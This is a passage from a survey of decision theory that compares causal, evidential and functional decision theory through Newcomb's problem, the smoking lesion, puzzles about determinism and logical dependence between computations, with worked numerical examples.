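Heckerman and Shachter think that Pearl's method assumes too much. Suppose an experimenter tests whether wealth makes people happy by giving a man a large sum and telling him that it is stolen. If he cares how he becomes rich, the gift affects his happiness directly as well as through his wealth, so it is not an intervention on wealth alone. But to see this, the experimenter must already know something about what causes happiness, which the experiment was meant to find out. Heckerman and Shachter prefer to start by asking whether a fact would be the same whatever the decision maker chose, a question that decision makers, in their experience, are comfortable answering.

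They call a fact unresponsive to a decision if, in every state of the world that the agent thinks possible, it has the same value whichever act she chooses. In symbols, X is unresponsive if X(S, D₁) = X(S, D₂) for every possible state S and any two acts D₁ and D₂. A smoker who is thinking of quitting has four states to consider:

| State of the world | If she continues | If she quits |
|---|---|---|
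| Smoking harms her | She gets cancer | She stays healthy |
| Smoking protects her | She stays healthy | She gets cancer |
| Smoking makes no difference, and she is prone to cancer | She gets cancer | She gets cancer |
| Smoking makes no difference, and she is not prone to cancer | She stays healthy | She stays healthy |

The smoker can never be certain which state she is in, because she cannot both continue smoking and quit. In the smoking-lesion world, she should rule out the states where smoking harms or protects her. In the states that remain, her decision does not affect whether she gets cancer.

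A fact can also respond to a decision only through another fact. Suppose a doctor recommends a treatment, and the patient's recovery may respond to the recommendation, but only in states where the recommendation changes whether he takes the treatment. Heckerman and Shachter then call taking the treatment a cause of recovery with respect to the recommendation. Because they define causes relative to a decision, they can say without contradiction that pressure causes volume when the agent is choosing weights, and that volume causes pressure when the agent is choosing where to lock the top.

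They also prove that a decision provides no information about a fact that is unresponsive to it. The proof assumes that the decision shares no causes with other facts, so observing it gives the agent no information about the state of the world. Without this assumption, a decision can be correlated with a fact that is unresponsive to it, as in the smoking lesion, where two thirds of smokers carry a gene that is unresponsive to smoking. One-boxers deny that the assumption holds in Newcomb's problem, so they would not accept the theorem as an argument for taking both boxes.

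The reverse does not hold, because a fact can respond to a decision even if its probability stays the same. Heckerman and Shachter's example is a bet on a fair coin. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet wins and the other loses, so winning is responsive to the choice of bet, but either bet has a 50% chance of winning. An agent whose graph had no arrow from her bet to her winning would still calculate both expected utilities correctly, so a missing arrow does not always lead to a wrong choice.

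Options that give each fact the same probability can still differ in value when the agent cares about several facts together. Gallow imagines a filter that lets through 90% of horizontally polarised photons and 10% of vertically polarised ones. The agent can send two photons that will turn out to have the same polarisation or two that will turn out to have opposite ones, and each photon is equally likely to be horizontal or vertical. Whichever pair she sends, each photon has a 50% chance of passing. But the chance that both pass is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 2 = 41% for a matching pair and 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% for an opposite pair. If she wins a prize only when both pass, a model that includes only each photon's separate chance of passing will not distinguish her options.

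### Causing an event and influencing whether it happens

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that what an act causes can differ from what depends on it counterfactually, and that decision theory should follow the counterfactuals. If he is right, the two can't be treated as interchangeable, as they have been so far. Gallow replies to him.

One of Hedden's cases concerns overdetermination, where an event has a backup cause. An agent wants a window broken and sees that somebody has just thrown a rock at it. If she does nothing, that rock will break the window. If she throws her own rock, it will knock the other aside and break the window instead. Suppose a broken window is worth 10 to her and the effort of throwing is worth −1. Throwing then gives her 9 and doing nothing gives her 10. But of these two options, only throwing would cause the window to break. If she counted only what each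 act causes, she would assign 9 to throwing and 0 to doing nothing, and she would throw.

Hedden concedes that every existing version of CDT tells her not to throw, but he objects that they do so by departing from their guiding idea, which is to judge acts by how likely they are to cause good results. Gallow answers that this idea conflates two causal relations. If she throws, she causes the breakage, and she may owe the owner a new window. But she has no influence over whether the window breaks, since it breaks either way. CDT concerns influence. Gallow admits that Lewis and Skyrms sometimes wrote as though it concerned causing, and explains that philosophers had not yet carefully separated the two.

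Another case turns on acts that the agent values for themselves. Before dinner she can go for a walk or sit at home, and somebody has already prepared either cake or jello. She likes walks and she likes cake. Going for a walk does not cause her to go for a walk, so Hedden suggests that CDT will give the walk no credit. Gallow replies with a calculation. Let a walk followed by cake be worth 4, a walk with jello or an evening at home with cake be worth 2, and home with jello be worth 0. If cake and jello are equally likely, Lewis's formula gives:

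- Walk: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3
- Stay at home: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

The walk gets its due because the formula assigns utility to an act and a hypothesis together.

Dorst gives an example in which counterfactual dependence covers more than a choice's effects. Suppose someone's only chance in her life to visit a zoo is today. If she goes, then a year ago she was exactly one year away from visiting a zoo. If she stays at home, she was not. This fact about last year depends counterfactually on today's choice, but the choice does not cause it. Lewis's version can handle the example because he requires the states in a decision to be about events distinct from the choice, and the fact that she was a year away from her visit is partly about the visit.

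Gallow argues persuasively that neither the window nor the walk gives an agent a reason to replace Lewis's formula. But Gallow's defence relies on defining causal counterfactuals as those that hold fixed whatever the choice does not influence. An agent who is unsure whether her choice influences a fact must settle that before she can use them, so she cannot use them to decide whether to hold a predictor's past guess fixed.

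### Intervening on the agent's decision theory

Sjölander complains that philosophers declare one decision theory better than another without saying what it means for a theory to do well. He proposes a test in which a policy-maker teaches everybody the same decision theory and measures how well they do on average. In the equations, teaching the theory is an intervention on a variable for the agent's decision theory, which influences her act.

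He then proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT under two conditions: the agents' beliefs are accurate, and the theory affects their welfare only through their acts. His model of the smoking lesion meets the second condition, so CDT does at least as well there if the beliefs are accurate. He also proposes a rule called personal decision theory, which does at least as well as either. Sjölander's CDT agents choose by the average effect of an act in the population, while personal decision theorists choose by its effect on themselves. Suppose smoking would be good for 60% of people and bad for the other 40%. CDT agents would all smoke and only 60% of them would do well, whereas personal decision theorists would all do well because each would smoke only if it was good for them. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the proof assumes that personal decision theorists know exactly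 what each act would do to them. An agent who uses Lewis's formula also takes account of whatever she knows about herself, and Sjölander suspects some authors had the personal version in mind.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent's decision theory can affect her welfare other than through her act, because the predictor may be able to detect which theory she follows. Let q be the amount by which following CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two boxes. Compared with EDT agents, CDT agents gain the $1,000 in the transparent box and lose q × $1,000,000 on average from the opaque one, so they do better only if q is below 0.1%. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, and teaching people CDT changes none of these, q is zero and CDT agents are $1,000 ahead. If the predictor can tell which theory an agent follows and is right about 99% of each group, q is 98%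 and EDT agents are $979,000 ahead.

EDT wins this second contest by a causal standard, because the test measures what teaching a theory would cause. A committed two-boxer can agree that she would be richer if someone had taught her EDT before the predictor examined her, and add that she can't change what she was taught by the time she faces the boxes. Structural equations work equally well for an intervention on her act and for one on the theory that shaped both the act and the prediction, so she can't use them to decide which of the two to suppose different.

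## What to hold fixed when the past determines the act

Facts outside an agent's control can jointly imply what she does, as Schwarz (2014) points out in *Decision-making under determinism*. This happens if physics is deterministic, meaning that the laws, plus a complete description of the world at one moment, settle what happens at every other moment. Suppose physics is deterministic and an agent keeps her arm down. The laws and the state of the world in 1900 then logically imply that she keeps it down. She can't affect either, which seems to be a reason to hold both fixed when she supposes that she raises her arm, but doing so makes her supposition contradictory.

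She therefore has to give up part of the past or part of the laws. On Lewis's account, the nearest world where she raises her arm matches ours until shortly before the act, when a small violation of our laws sends the arm up. An intervention in a causal model is similar, since it also leaves the act's causes as they were. Cian Dorr keeps the laws and lets the past differ, possibly only in tiny details. In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) describes a puzzle, because determinism puts pressure on people to deny counterfactuals they find intuitive.

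### Ahmed's bet on the past

The bet on whether the past and the laws guarantee that the agent keeps her arm down, which earlier served as an argument for EDT, comes from Ahmed (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*. Let q be her probability that they do guarantee it. If she holds the past and the laws fixed, she uses the same q for both acts:

- Raise arm: q × $10 − (1 − q) × $1 = $11q − $1
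- Keep arm down: q × $1 − (1 − q) × $10 = $11q − $10

Raising her arm is $9 better for every value of q. If q is 50%, she expects to gain $4.50 by raising it, although she is certain that anyone who raises her arm in this bet loses $1. Ahmed concludes that the case refutes CDT.

The exact payoffs matter. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a later blog post, Schwarz at one point reverses the payoffs for keeping the arm down, so that keeping it down costs $10 if the guarantee holds and pays $1 if it doesn't. The agent would then lose money whatever she did, but would lose less by raising her arm.

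Schwarz's main criticism does not depend on this slip. If the bookmaker settles the bet by watching her arm, her payoff depends only on her act, and CDT also recommends keeping the arm down. The wording of the bet can also make her payoff depend only on her act. "The past is such that it causes you to keep your arm down" may mean little more than that she will keep it down and that this won't be a matter of chance. She can make that false by raising her arm. Ahmed needs a proposition purely about the distant past, such as a long list of possible states of the world. If the bet is on that kind of proposition, Schwarz leans towards raising the arm, because he sees the past state as like the prediction in Newcomb's problem, which she can't alter.

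Dorr's kind of supposition gives Ahmed's preferred answer. If she raised her arm, the laws would be the same and the past would be one that leads to a raised arm, so she would lose $1. But Kment shows that the problem returns if the bet is changed slightly. The new bet is on whether the laws, whatever they may be, would turn yesterday's actual state of the world into a lowered arm. Dorr's supposition holds the laws fixed, and the bet is about the actual past whichever act she supposes, so the answer is the same for both acts. Raising her arm again comes out $9 better, even though she is certain to lose by it.

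### Elga's two problems

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that switching from one of these two suppositions to the other does not remove the difficulty. His agent is more than 50% confident in a particular deterministic theory, D. She faces two problems, and in each she either raises her hand or leaves it down.

In the laws problem, raising her hand counts as endorsing D and leaving it down counts as denying D. She gets 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong. It seems obvious that she should endorse the theory she thinks is probably true.

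In the past problem, H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, implies that she raises her hand. She gets a large prize M if H is true, and a small prize T if she leaves her hand down. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, where H being true corresponds to the million being in the opaque box, and leaving her hand down corresponds to taking both boxes. A causal decision theorist should leave her hand down.

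Suppose that she is 90% confident in D and thinks she is equally likely to raise her hand or not. Suppose also that H has a 50% chance of being true if D is false, and that M is $1,000,000 and T is $1,000. The two ways of supposing then give:

| | Past held fixed | Laws held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she is right if she endorses D | 45% | 90% |
| Chance that she is right if she denies D | 55% | 10% |
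| Past problem: raise hand | $500,000 | $950,000 |
| Past problem: leave hand down | $501,000 | $51,000 |

When she holds the past fixed, she gives half of her probability to pasts from which D would lead to a lowered hand. If she supposes that she raises her hand, D must be false in all of those cases, so she denies a theory she is 90% sure of. When she holds the laws fixed, she endorses the theory but gives up $1,000 in the hope that the world was in a better state in 1900.

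Elga's proof covers every other way of supposing too. If D is true, H is true when she raises her hand and false when she does not, so two of the combinations below have zero probability. The letters stand for whatever probabilities a theory gives to the rest:

| | D and H | H without D | D without H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Suppose she leaves it down | 0 | d | e | f |

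In the laws problem, endorsing D is right with probability a, and denying it is right with probability d + f. Endorsing is better only if a is greater than d + f, so a must be greater than d.

In the past problem, leaving her hand down must be better no matter how small T is compared with M. So supposing that she raises her hand cannot make H more probable, which means a + b is at most d. Then a is also at most d, which contradicts the requirement from the laws problem.

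Elga calls the key assumption "Suppositional". It requires an option's value to be its expected utility on the supposition that the agent takes it, with the same method of supposing used in both problems. The theories of Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce fit this description. So does EDT, but evidentialists are willing to raise their hands in the past problem.

Elga also shows that an agent who thinks D more likely than not cannot leave the probabilities of both H and D unchanged. If she supposes that she raises her hand, D implies H, so H must be at least as probable as D. If she supposes that she leaves it down, D implies not-H, so not-H must be at least as probable as D. Unchanged probabilities can meet both conditions only if the probability of D is 50% or less.

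One could drop the assumption by holding the laws fixed in the laws problem and the past fixed in the past problem. McNamara defends a context-dependent version of CDT in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*. Elga worries that anyone taking this approach must specify which supposition goes with which decision, and that this is hard when prizes depend on both the past and the laws.

### Beliefs that shift during the decision

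Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts Elga's algebra but denies that the agent must have the same beliefs in both problems by the time she acts. Fusco treats the laws as a very accurate predictor. As in Skyrms's model of deliberation, the agent's own leanings give her evidence, in this case about the prediction, and that evidence can change which act looks best.

In one of Fusco's examples, a woman can stay in Hoboken or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the woman to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected the woman to go. The woman starts out 75% confident that she will stay. Staying is then worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75, and the gap widens as she becomes more confident that she will stay. But if she could raise her confidence that she will go above 40%, going would look better.

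A different predictor has put $20 in the woman's bank account if the predictor expected her to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever the prediction was. Going is now $5 better whatever her level of confidence. So she can start with the same beliefs in both cases, stay in the first and go in the second, and be certain each time that she chose the better option. Fusco says the same about Elga's agent, who can become sure in the laws problem that she will raise her hand and sure in the past problem that she will not.

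When the agent faces both of Elga's problems at once, Fusco treats them as a single decision and adds up the prizes. If leaving her hand down pays $1,000 and betting correctly on D pays $2,000, the agent can reasonably raise her hand. If the bet on D pays only $100, leaving her hand down is better whatever D predicts.

Fusco gives up the idea that an agent's beliefs should not depend on what she wants, since the prizes affect what the agent expects to do and therefore what she believes about the past. But if supposing an act never changes the probability of H, then a + b equals d, so a cannot be greater than d + f, however confident the agent has become that she will raise her hand. To endorse D, the agent still needs a way of supposing acts that lets the past vary in the laws problem, and Fusco deliberately says very little about how supposition works. Shifting beliefs would not help with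 Ahmed's bet either, because raising the arm is $9 better at every level of confidence.

### Ignoring outcomes that break the laws

Sandgren and Williamson, in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep the counterfactuals of standard CDT but argue that an agent should give no weight to outcomes she takes to violate the laws. In Ahmed's bet, the agent is certain that raising her arm and winning $10 would violate the laws, as would keeping it down and losing $10. After she discards both outcomes, raising her arm is worth −$1 and keeping it down is worth $1.

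This rule doesn't help in the laws problem. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, admit that under standard CDT an agent should deny Newtonian physics however confident she is of it. They blame the usual way of evaluating counterfactuals, on which the laws would have been broken if she had acted differently. According to Kment, they offer two remedies. One is to use impossible worlds, in which the agent acts differently although the past and the laws stay the same. This gives up the requirement that a supposition be consistent. The other is to deny that the laws problem is a genuine decision, which gives up the apparently obvious answer that she should endorse Newtonian physics.

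Joyce also doubts that an agent has a real choice if determinism is true, and concludes that she should compare her options on the assumption that it is false. Kment replies with an agent who is almost certain of determinism. One bet pays her $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The other costs her $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning she should take the second bet because it pays $1 more if determinism is false, even though she is almost certain that it will cost her $1,000,000.

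Kment also has a counterexample to Sandgren and Williamson's rule. A coin tossed yesterday had a 60% chance of landing tails. The agent is certain of determinism but doesn't know how the coin landed. If she raises her arm, she wins $1 if the coin landed heads or if the past and the laws guarantee that she keeps her arm down. If she keeps it down, she wins $1 only if the coin landed tails and the past and the laws guarantee that she keeps it down. Either act could lead to a win or a loss without breaking any laws, so the rule gives her nothing to discard. With the past held fixed, raising her arm has the better chance of winning by 40 percentage points. But if she raises it, the past and the laws didn't guarantee that she would keep it down, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, a 40% chance. If she keeps it down, they did guarantee it, so she wins if the coin landed tails, a 60% chance.

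Sandgren and Williamson want the rule always to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that it does.

### Matching the facts that a decision leaves unaffected

Kment's own theory holds fixed the facts that a decision does not causally affect, including the laws and, unless causes can work backwards, the whole past. To evaluate an option, the agent considers possible worlds where she takes it and these facts are as they actually are. There are no such worlds if the facts rule the option out, so she evaluates each option on the assumption that they are compatible with it. In Ahmed's bet, she evaluates raising her arm on the assumption that the past and the laws do not guarantee a lowered arm, so she expects to lose $1 by raising it.

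If she is certain that the unaffected facts determine her act, this rule agrees with EDT, because the facts are compatible with an option only if she takes it. If she is certain that they do not determine her act, every option is compatible with them and the rule agrees with CDT. If she is unsure, the value of an option is a weighted average:

U(A) = P(determined | A possible) × EDT value + P(not determined | A possible) × CDT value

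"A possible" means that the facts the agent's act doesn't affect are compatible with A. The agent calculates the EDT value assuming that these facts determine her act, and the CDT value assuming that they don't.

Under this rule, an agent who is certain of determinism can't rely on the dominance argument for taking both boxes, and she should take one box even if the predictor is only 99% reliable. The rule also makes the values of her options jump. Suppose she thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, and that the past gives one of her two acts a 99.99% chance without determining which she performs. Taking one box is then worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If she becomes certain that the past determines her act, the values become $990,000 and $11,000, as in EDT. Kment replies that the jump is reasonable, because her probability that the box is full, given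 that an option is possible, jumps as well.

His rule also implies that an agent should sometimes deny a theory that she thinks is probably true. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a deterministic theory is true and the past determines that she denies it, a 10% chance that it is true and the past determines that she asserts it, and a 30% chance that it is false and nothing determines her act. To evaluate asserting the theory, she sets the 60% aside, which leaves a 10 in 40 chance (25%) that she would be right. To evaluate denying it, she sets the 10% aside, which leaves a 30 in 90 chance (about 33%). By the rule, she should therefore deny the theory, even though she is 70% sure of it. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but it requires giving up the verdict that Elga thought obvious, at least in some cases.

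### Knowledge of the future

Reliable news from the future can create the same conflict without determinism. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow imagines two Christmas presents, one for the agent and one for her sister. One contains a toy and the other contains coal. The agent has a decorative sticker that makes no difference to who gets which present. An oracle who can see the future tells her that the present she puts the sticker on will turn out to contain the toy.

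If she holds the truth of the oracle's statement fixed, the toy's location varies with the sticker, so she should put the sticker on her own present. If she holds the contents of the presents fixed, it doesn't matter where the sticker goes. She can't hold everything fixed, because the contents and the oracle's statement together imply where she will put it. Gallow supposes that her choice does not depend on its own causes and works out what would follow. If the toy is in her present, putting the sticker on her sister's would mean the sticker was on the coal. This gives up an inference she believes is valid, since she trusts the oracle's statement that the sticker will be on the toy.

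Gallow argues that such cases raise no new problem for CDT, and that some of them are problems for theories of supposition instead. His version of CDT combines the agent's beliefs, her desires and a function that gives the probability of each outcome if she were to take an option. He leaves open how to define that function, and allows that Lewis's definition may go wrong when an agent has foreknowledge. But Elga's proof applies to every function of this kind, so a better theory of supposition would still not produce both answers that causal decision theorists want in Elga's two problems.

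## Dependence between computations

An agent can know every physical fact that bears on its choice and still not know what it will choose, because it has not finished working out the answer. Its uncertainty is like that of someone who has not yet worked out a sum. This is called logical uncertainty, because definitions alone settle the answer. Yudkowsky built timeless decision theory (TDT), the forerunner of FDT, on the claim that a dependence model must represent this kind of uncertainty.

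### Two calculators

Suppose somebody seals copies of a letter in two envelopes and sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. A person who has not read the letter can learn what the Venus envelope contains by opening the one on Mars, because the letter is a common cause of both contents. A person who read it beforehand learns nothing about one envelope from the other. More generally, in a causal graph, if neither of two events causes the other, an observer who knows all their common causes and has seen nothing that both events influence learns nothing about one from the other.

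*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* describes a case that seems to break this rule. A factory on Earth sets two calculators to compute 123 × 456 and ships one to Mars and one to Venus. An observer has inspected both completely but has not done the multiplication. If she sees that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, she can conclude that the Venus calculator does too. Yet she already knew every physical cause that the two displays share, so by the rule, seeing one should not have changed what she expected of the other. Yudkowsky keeps the rule by adding a variable to the graph for the unknown result of 123 × 456, with an arrow to each display.

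Yudkowsky also works out what it would cost to leave this variable out. Two calculators are about to multiply 678 by 987, and a reliable source says that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. Somebody who has not done the sum gives each answer a probability of 50%. Without the extra variable, her graph treats the displays like two separate coin tosses:

| | Without the variable | With the variable |
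|---|---|---|
| Both show 669,186 | 25% | 50% |
| Both show 669,168 | 25% | 50% |
| They show different answers | 50% | 0% |

If she trusted the graph without the variable, she would pay 10 cents for a bet that wins $100 if the first calculator shows 669,186 and the second shows 669,168. That bet can win only if a calculator malfunctions.

The added variable also accounts for errors. If two calculators show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086, most people will conclude that the third is wrong. As *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* points out, they are treating the displays as fallible effects of a single correct answer.

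Yudkowsky's variable represents the observer's uncertainty, and he does not claim that numbers act on calculators. An observer who knew every consequence of her beliefs would not need the variable. He also distinguishes a computation, such as 123 × 456, from an algorithm, such as multiplication, whose output depends on its input. Two agents who follow the same decision theory but have different information run different computations and may reach unrelated answers.

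This is a strong argument about inference, but a committed two-boxer could accept the extra variable and still intervene only on her own act. Yudkowsky grants that using such graphs does not commit anyone to his decision rule.

### Predictors and twins

Suppose the agent is a computer program, and the predictor has a copy of its code and a faster computer. The agent can read its own code and the predictor's, so it knows the physical causes that its act and the prediction share. It still does not know what it will choose, but it expects the prediction to match its choice. Yudkowsky argues that the only common cause left is the unknown output of the agent's own decision computation, on which the act and the prediction both depend, like the displays on Mars and Venus.

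TDT tells the agent to intervene on that output:

EU(A) = Σ_O U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of the universe)

To evaluate an act A, the agent adds up the utilities of the possible outcomes O, weighting each by how probable it would be if "this computation", the one the agent is now carrying out, yielded A. The act and the prediction depend on the computation's output, so they change with it, while everything the computation itself depends on stays fixed. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent's desires are among the computation's inputs, so she takes them as given and learns nothing more about her genes by supposing that she smokes.

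Cutting the upstream links also prevents an agent from wrongly inferring an option's value from the supposition that it picked that option. For example, an agent might know that it always picks its best option, and that one option is worth 7 and another 6. If it supposed that it picked the option worth 6 and reasoned backwards, it could infer that this option must be worth at least 7.

FDT has the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent probabilities P, a graph G and observations x, and have it pick the act a with the highest value of

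E[U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

Here E is the expected value and "do" marks an intervention. CDT intervenes on the physical act instead. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that FDT tracks subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on it, even if humans built one and aliens built the other on the far side of the universe. The colors of two pink calculators have no such connection, because if the buyer of one had chosen green, the other would still be pink.

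The prisoner's dilemma with a twin shows what follows for choices. Two people who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent holds her twin's choice fixed, sees that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, and defects. Her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. An FDT agent compares the $1,000,000 she would get if their shared reasoning ended in "cooperate" with the $1,000 she would get if it ended in "defect", and cooperates. The twin need not be a perfect copy. If the two choices would match with probability r whichever choice the agent's reasoning produced, cooperating is worth r × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,001,000 − r × $1,000,000. Cooperating is better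 when r is above 50.05%.

Neither twin's act influences the other's. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, whom Yudkowsky and Soares list among their forerunners, has pointed out that a coarse causal model can represent a common cause as mutual dependence. If a graph has a variable for each twin's act but none for their shared reasoning, it can represent that the acts vary together only by making each depend on the other.

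Yudkowsky and Soares's requirement that "all and only" the things that depend on the output should vary gives a different pattern from either older theory:

| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction in Newcomb's problem | Varies | Fixed | Varies |
| Twin's choice | Varies | Fixed | Varies |
| Cancer in the smoking lesion (no tickle) | Varies | Fixed | Fixed |
| Termites in XOR blackmail | Varies | Fixed | Fixed |

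Someone has to draw the graph that produces this attractive pattern. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no method for discovering its dependencies from observation and experiment, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

### Full and partial dependence

Yudkowsky's definition of dependence between computations, quoted by Gary Drescher in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), provides part of a method for identifying such dependence. Let C be the agent's decision computation and D another computation, such as the predictor's. D depends on C if the agent can learn something new about D's output by supposing outputs of C, given what it has worked out so far. D depends fully on C if supposing any one of C's possible outputs lets the agent work out D's output.

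Suppose an agent must choose one of four numbered doors, and three programs try to predict her:

| Output of C | Program that copies C | Program that reports only odd or even | Program that cannot tell 3 from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Odd | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | Even | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | Odd | 3 or 4 |
| 4 | 4 | Even | 3 or 4 |

The copy and the program that reports only odd or even both depend fully on C. Nobody could work out the door from the odd/even report, but the definition requires only that C's output settle D's, not the reverse. The program that cannot distinguish 3 from 4 depends on C only partially, because supposing that C outputs 3 rules out two of the program's four possible reports without settling which of the other two it will give.

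With partial dependence, the agent has to fall back on probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, the arithmetic is easy once it has them:

| Predictor's program | Box full if C outputs one box | Box full if C outputs two | Value of one box | Value of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies C | 100% | 0% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Copies C, but also requires an unknown digit to be 7 | 10% | 0% | $100,000 | $1,000 |
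| Approximates C | 80% | 20% | $800,000 | $201,000 |
| Ignores C | 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Taking one box is better whenever the opaque box is more than 0.1 percentage points likelier to contain the million if the agent takes one box than if it takes both. This requires far less than full dependence.

Finding the probabilities is the hard part. If D is a copy of C, the agent knows what D would output without estimating anything, but if D is a person with a good sense of character, the agent has to judge how that person's impression would differ if C had a different output. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists computations that reason abstractly about other computations, without simulating them exactly, among the cases where TDT has no rule yet for drawing the graph.

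The definition also makes dependence relative to what the agent has worked out, so an agent that has not noticed a copy of C inside the predictor will miss a dependence. Drescher's own objection was that the definition counts too many facts as dependent on the agent's choice, because an agent can validly infer a fact from its choice without having any control over that fact.

### Supposing that a sum has a different answer

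If a procedure outputs "one box" on a given input, it does so as necessarily as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. To evaluate taking two boxes, an FDT agent must suppose that the procedure outputs something it could not output. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody has a satisfactory account of counterpossibles, but reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false. This reply helps an agent that is still deliberating, but it helps less once the agent has worked out what its procedure outputs, because the agent no longer shares the mathematicians' uncertainty.

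Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee's report on the paper, that in mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. If the procedure in fact outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "two boxes" lets one derive that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square. The material conditional is useless for choice because of the same defect.

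He adds that the agent's probabilities would become incoherent. While supposing the impossible output, she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false. It is also unclear whether a procedure that gave a different answer to this problem would still give the same answers to other problems. If it would not, an agent could choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

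Schwarz suggests a way to avoid supposing something impossible. The agent can suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is true of some agents and false of others, but not impossible. Kocurek develops the idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. "My decision procedure" can mean the function the agent actually runs, or whichever function she would run in the situation she imagines. On the second reading, supposing that her procedure outputs "two boxes" means imagining an agent with a different procedure, whom the predictor would have found to be a two-boxer. Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks this is enough to give the answers that FDT's supporters want in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. Most people do not know which function describes their decision-making, so they never need the impossible supposition, but a program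 that can read its own code might.

The second reading works well when the predictor examines the agent, but I doubt that it covers every twin. If somebody had set the Mars calculator to a different calculation, the Venus calculator would still be multiplying 123 by 456. Similarly, if the agent had run a different procedure, a twin who acquired the original procedure independently would still be running it. For FDT to recommend cooperating with such a twin, the agent has to suppose that the shared function has a different output.

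Kocurek also answers the worry about coherence. When somebody supposes a contradiction, the words in her supposition, including "not" and "and", can take on unusual meanings, while the theorist describing her still uses them normally. Her probabilities then obey the usual laws in the theorist's language. This explains how an agent can coherently suppose something impossible, but not which impossible suppositions she should make. Kocurek says the reasonable reinterpretations depend on context, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether the prediction should vary with the choice.

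A 2026 proposal for making FDT usable tries to get the graph from the agent's probabilities, though one step still relies on intuition. Statisticians can narrow down a causal graph by checking which variables stop being correlated once they know the values of others. An agent with probabilities for logical facts could run the same checks on them, but only while it is uncertain. Once it knows that 123 × 456 is 56,088, that result is no longer correlated with anything. The proposal therefore has the agent return to an earlier state of ignorance, for example by rewinding a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it runs. To suppose an act, the agent forgets whatever lies downstream of its output, even things it has already seen, and then sets the output directly to that act.

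### Which programs count as the same

FDT seems to need a fact about whether two physical systems compute the same function. The philosopher William MacAskill, a critic of FDT, imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. He thinks that whether the two run the same algorithm depends on how one interprets the sign, and that there is no further fact to discover.

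Yudkowsky's definition makes it less important to settle whether the two calculators run the same algorithm. Anyone who sees ours show 4 can infer that the foreign one shows −4 for the same sum, so their outputs are fully dependent either way.

MacAskill's other worry is harder to answer. Predictors range from perfect simulators to people who rely on crude signs, and somewhere along that range FDT must switch from recommending one box to recommending two. Suppose that Scots usually take one box, the English usually take two, and the predictor bases the prediction on nationality alone. An agent's nationality is then evidence about their choice, but taking one box does not change their nationality, and so does not change the prediction.

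Another proposal from 2026, "pragmatic" FDT, drops logical counterfactuals and builds on such differences. The agent first works out which action CDT recommends and that action's expected value under CDT. It then looks for parts of the world that mirror its own decision process, using ordinary evidence such as shared code or tests on many inputs. For each likely match, it calculates what it could expect to gain by choosing as though the match held, allowing for the chance that it does not. If none of these values is higher than the CDT value, it follows CDT. The agent takes both boxes in the nationality case, where it finds no match, and one box when the predictor simulates it, because the match is then obvious.

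Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the predictor simulates it, and that otherwise the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. Taking only the opaque box is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $500,000 = $550,000. Taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $501,000 = $451,000, so an agent that follows CDT takes only the opaque box.

Taken literally, the comparison fails for an agent who starts out 99.99% sure that the box is full. Her CDT figure for taking both boxes would be $1,000,900, and one box can't be worth more than $1,000,000, so she would take both even from a perfect simulator. She could avoid this by evaluating both options with the same allowance for a match. Taking one box would then be better whenever the chance of a match was above 0.1%.

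### Do FDT agents do better?

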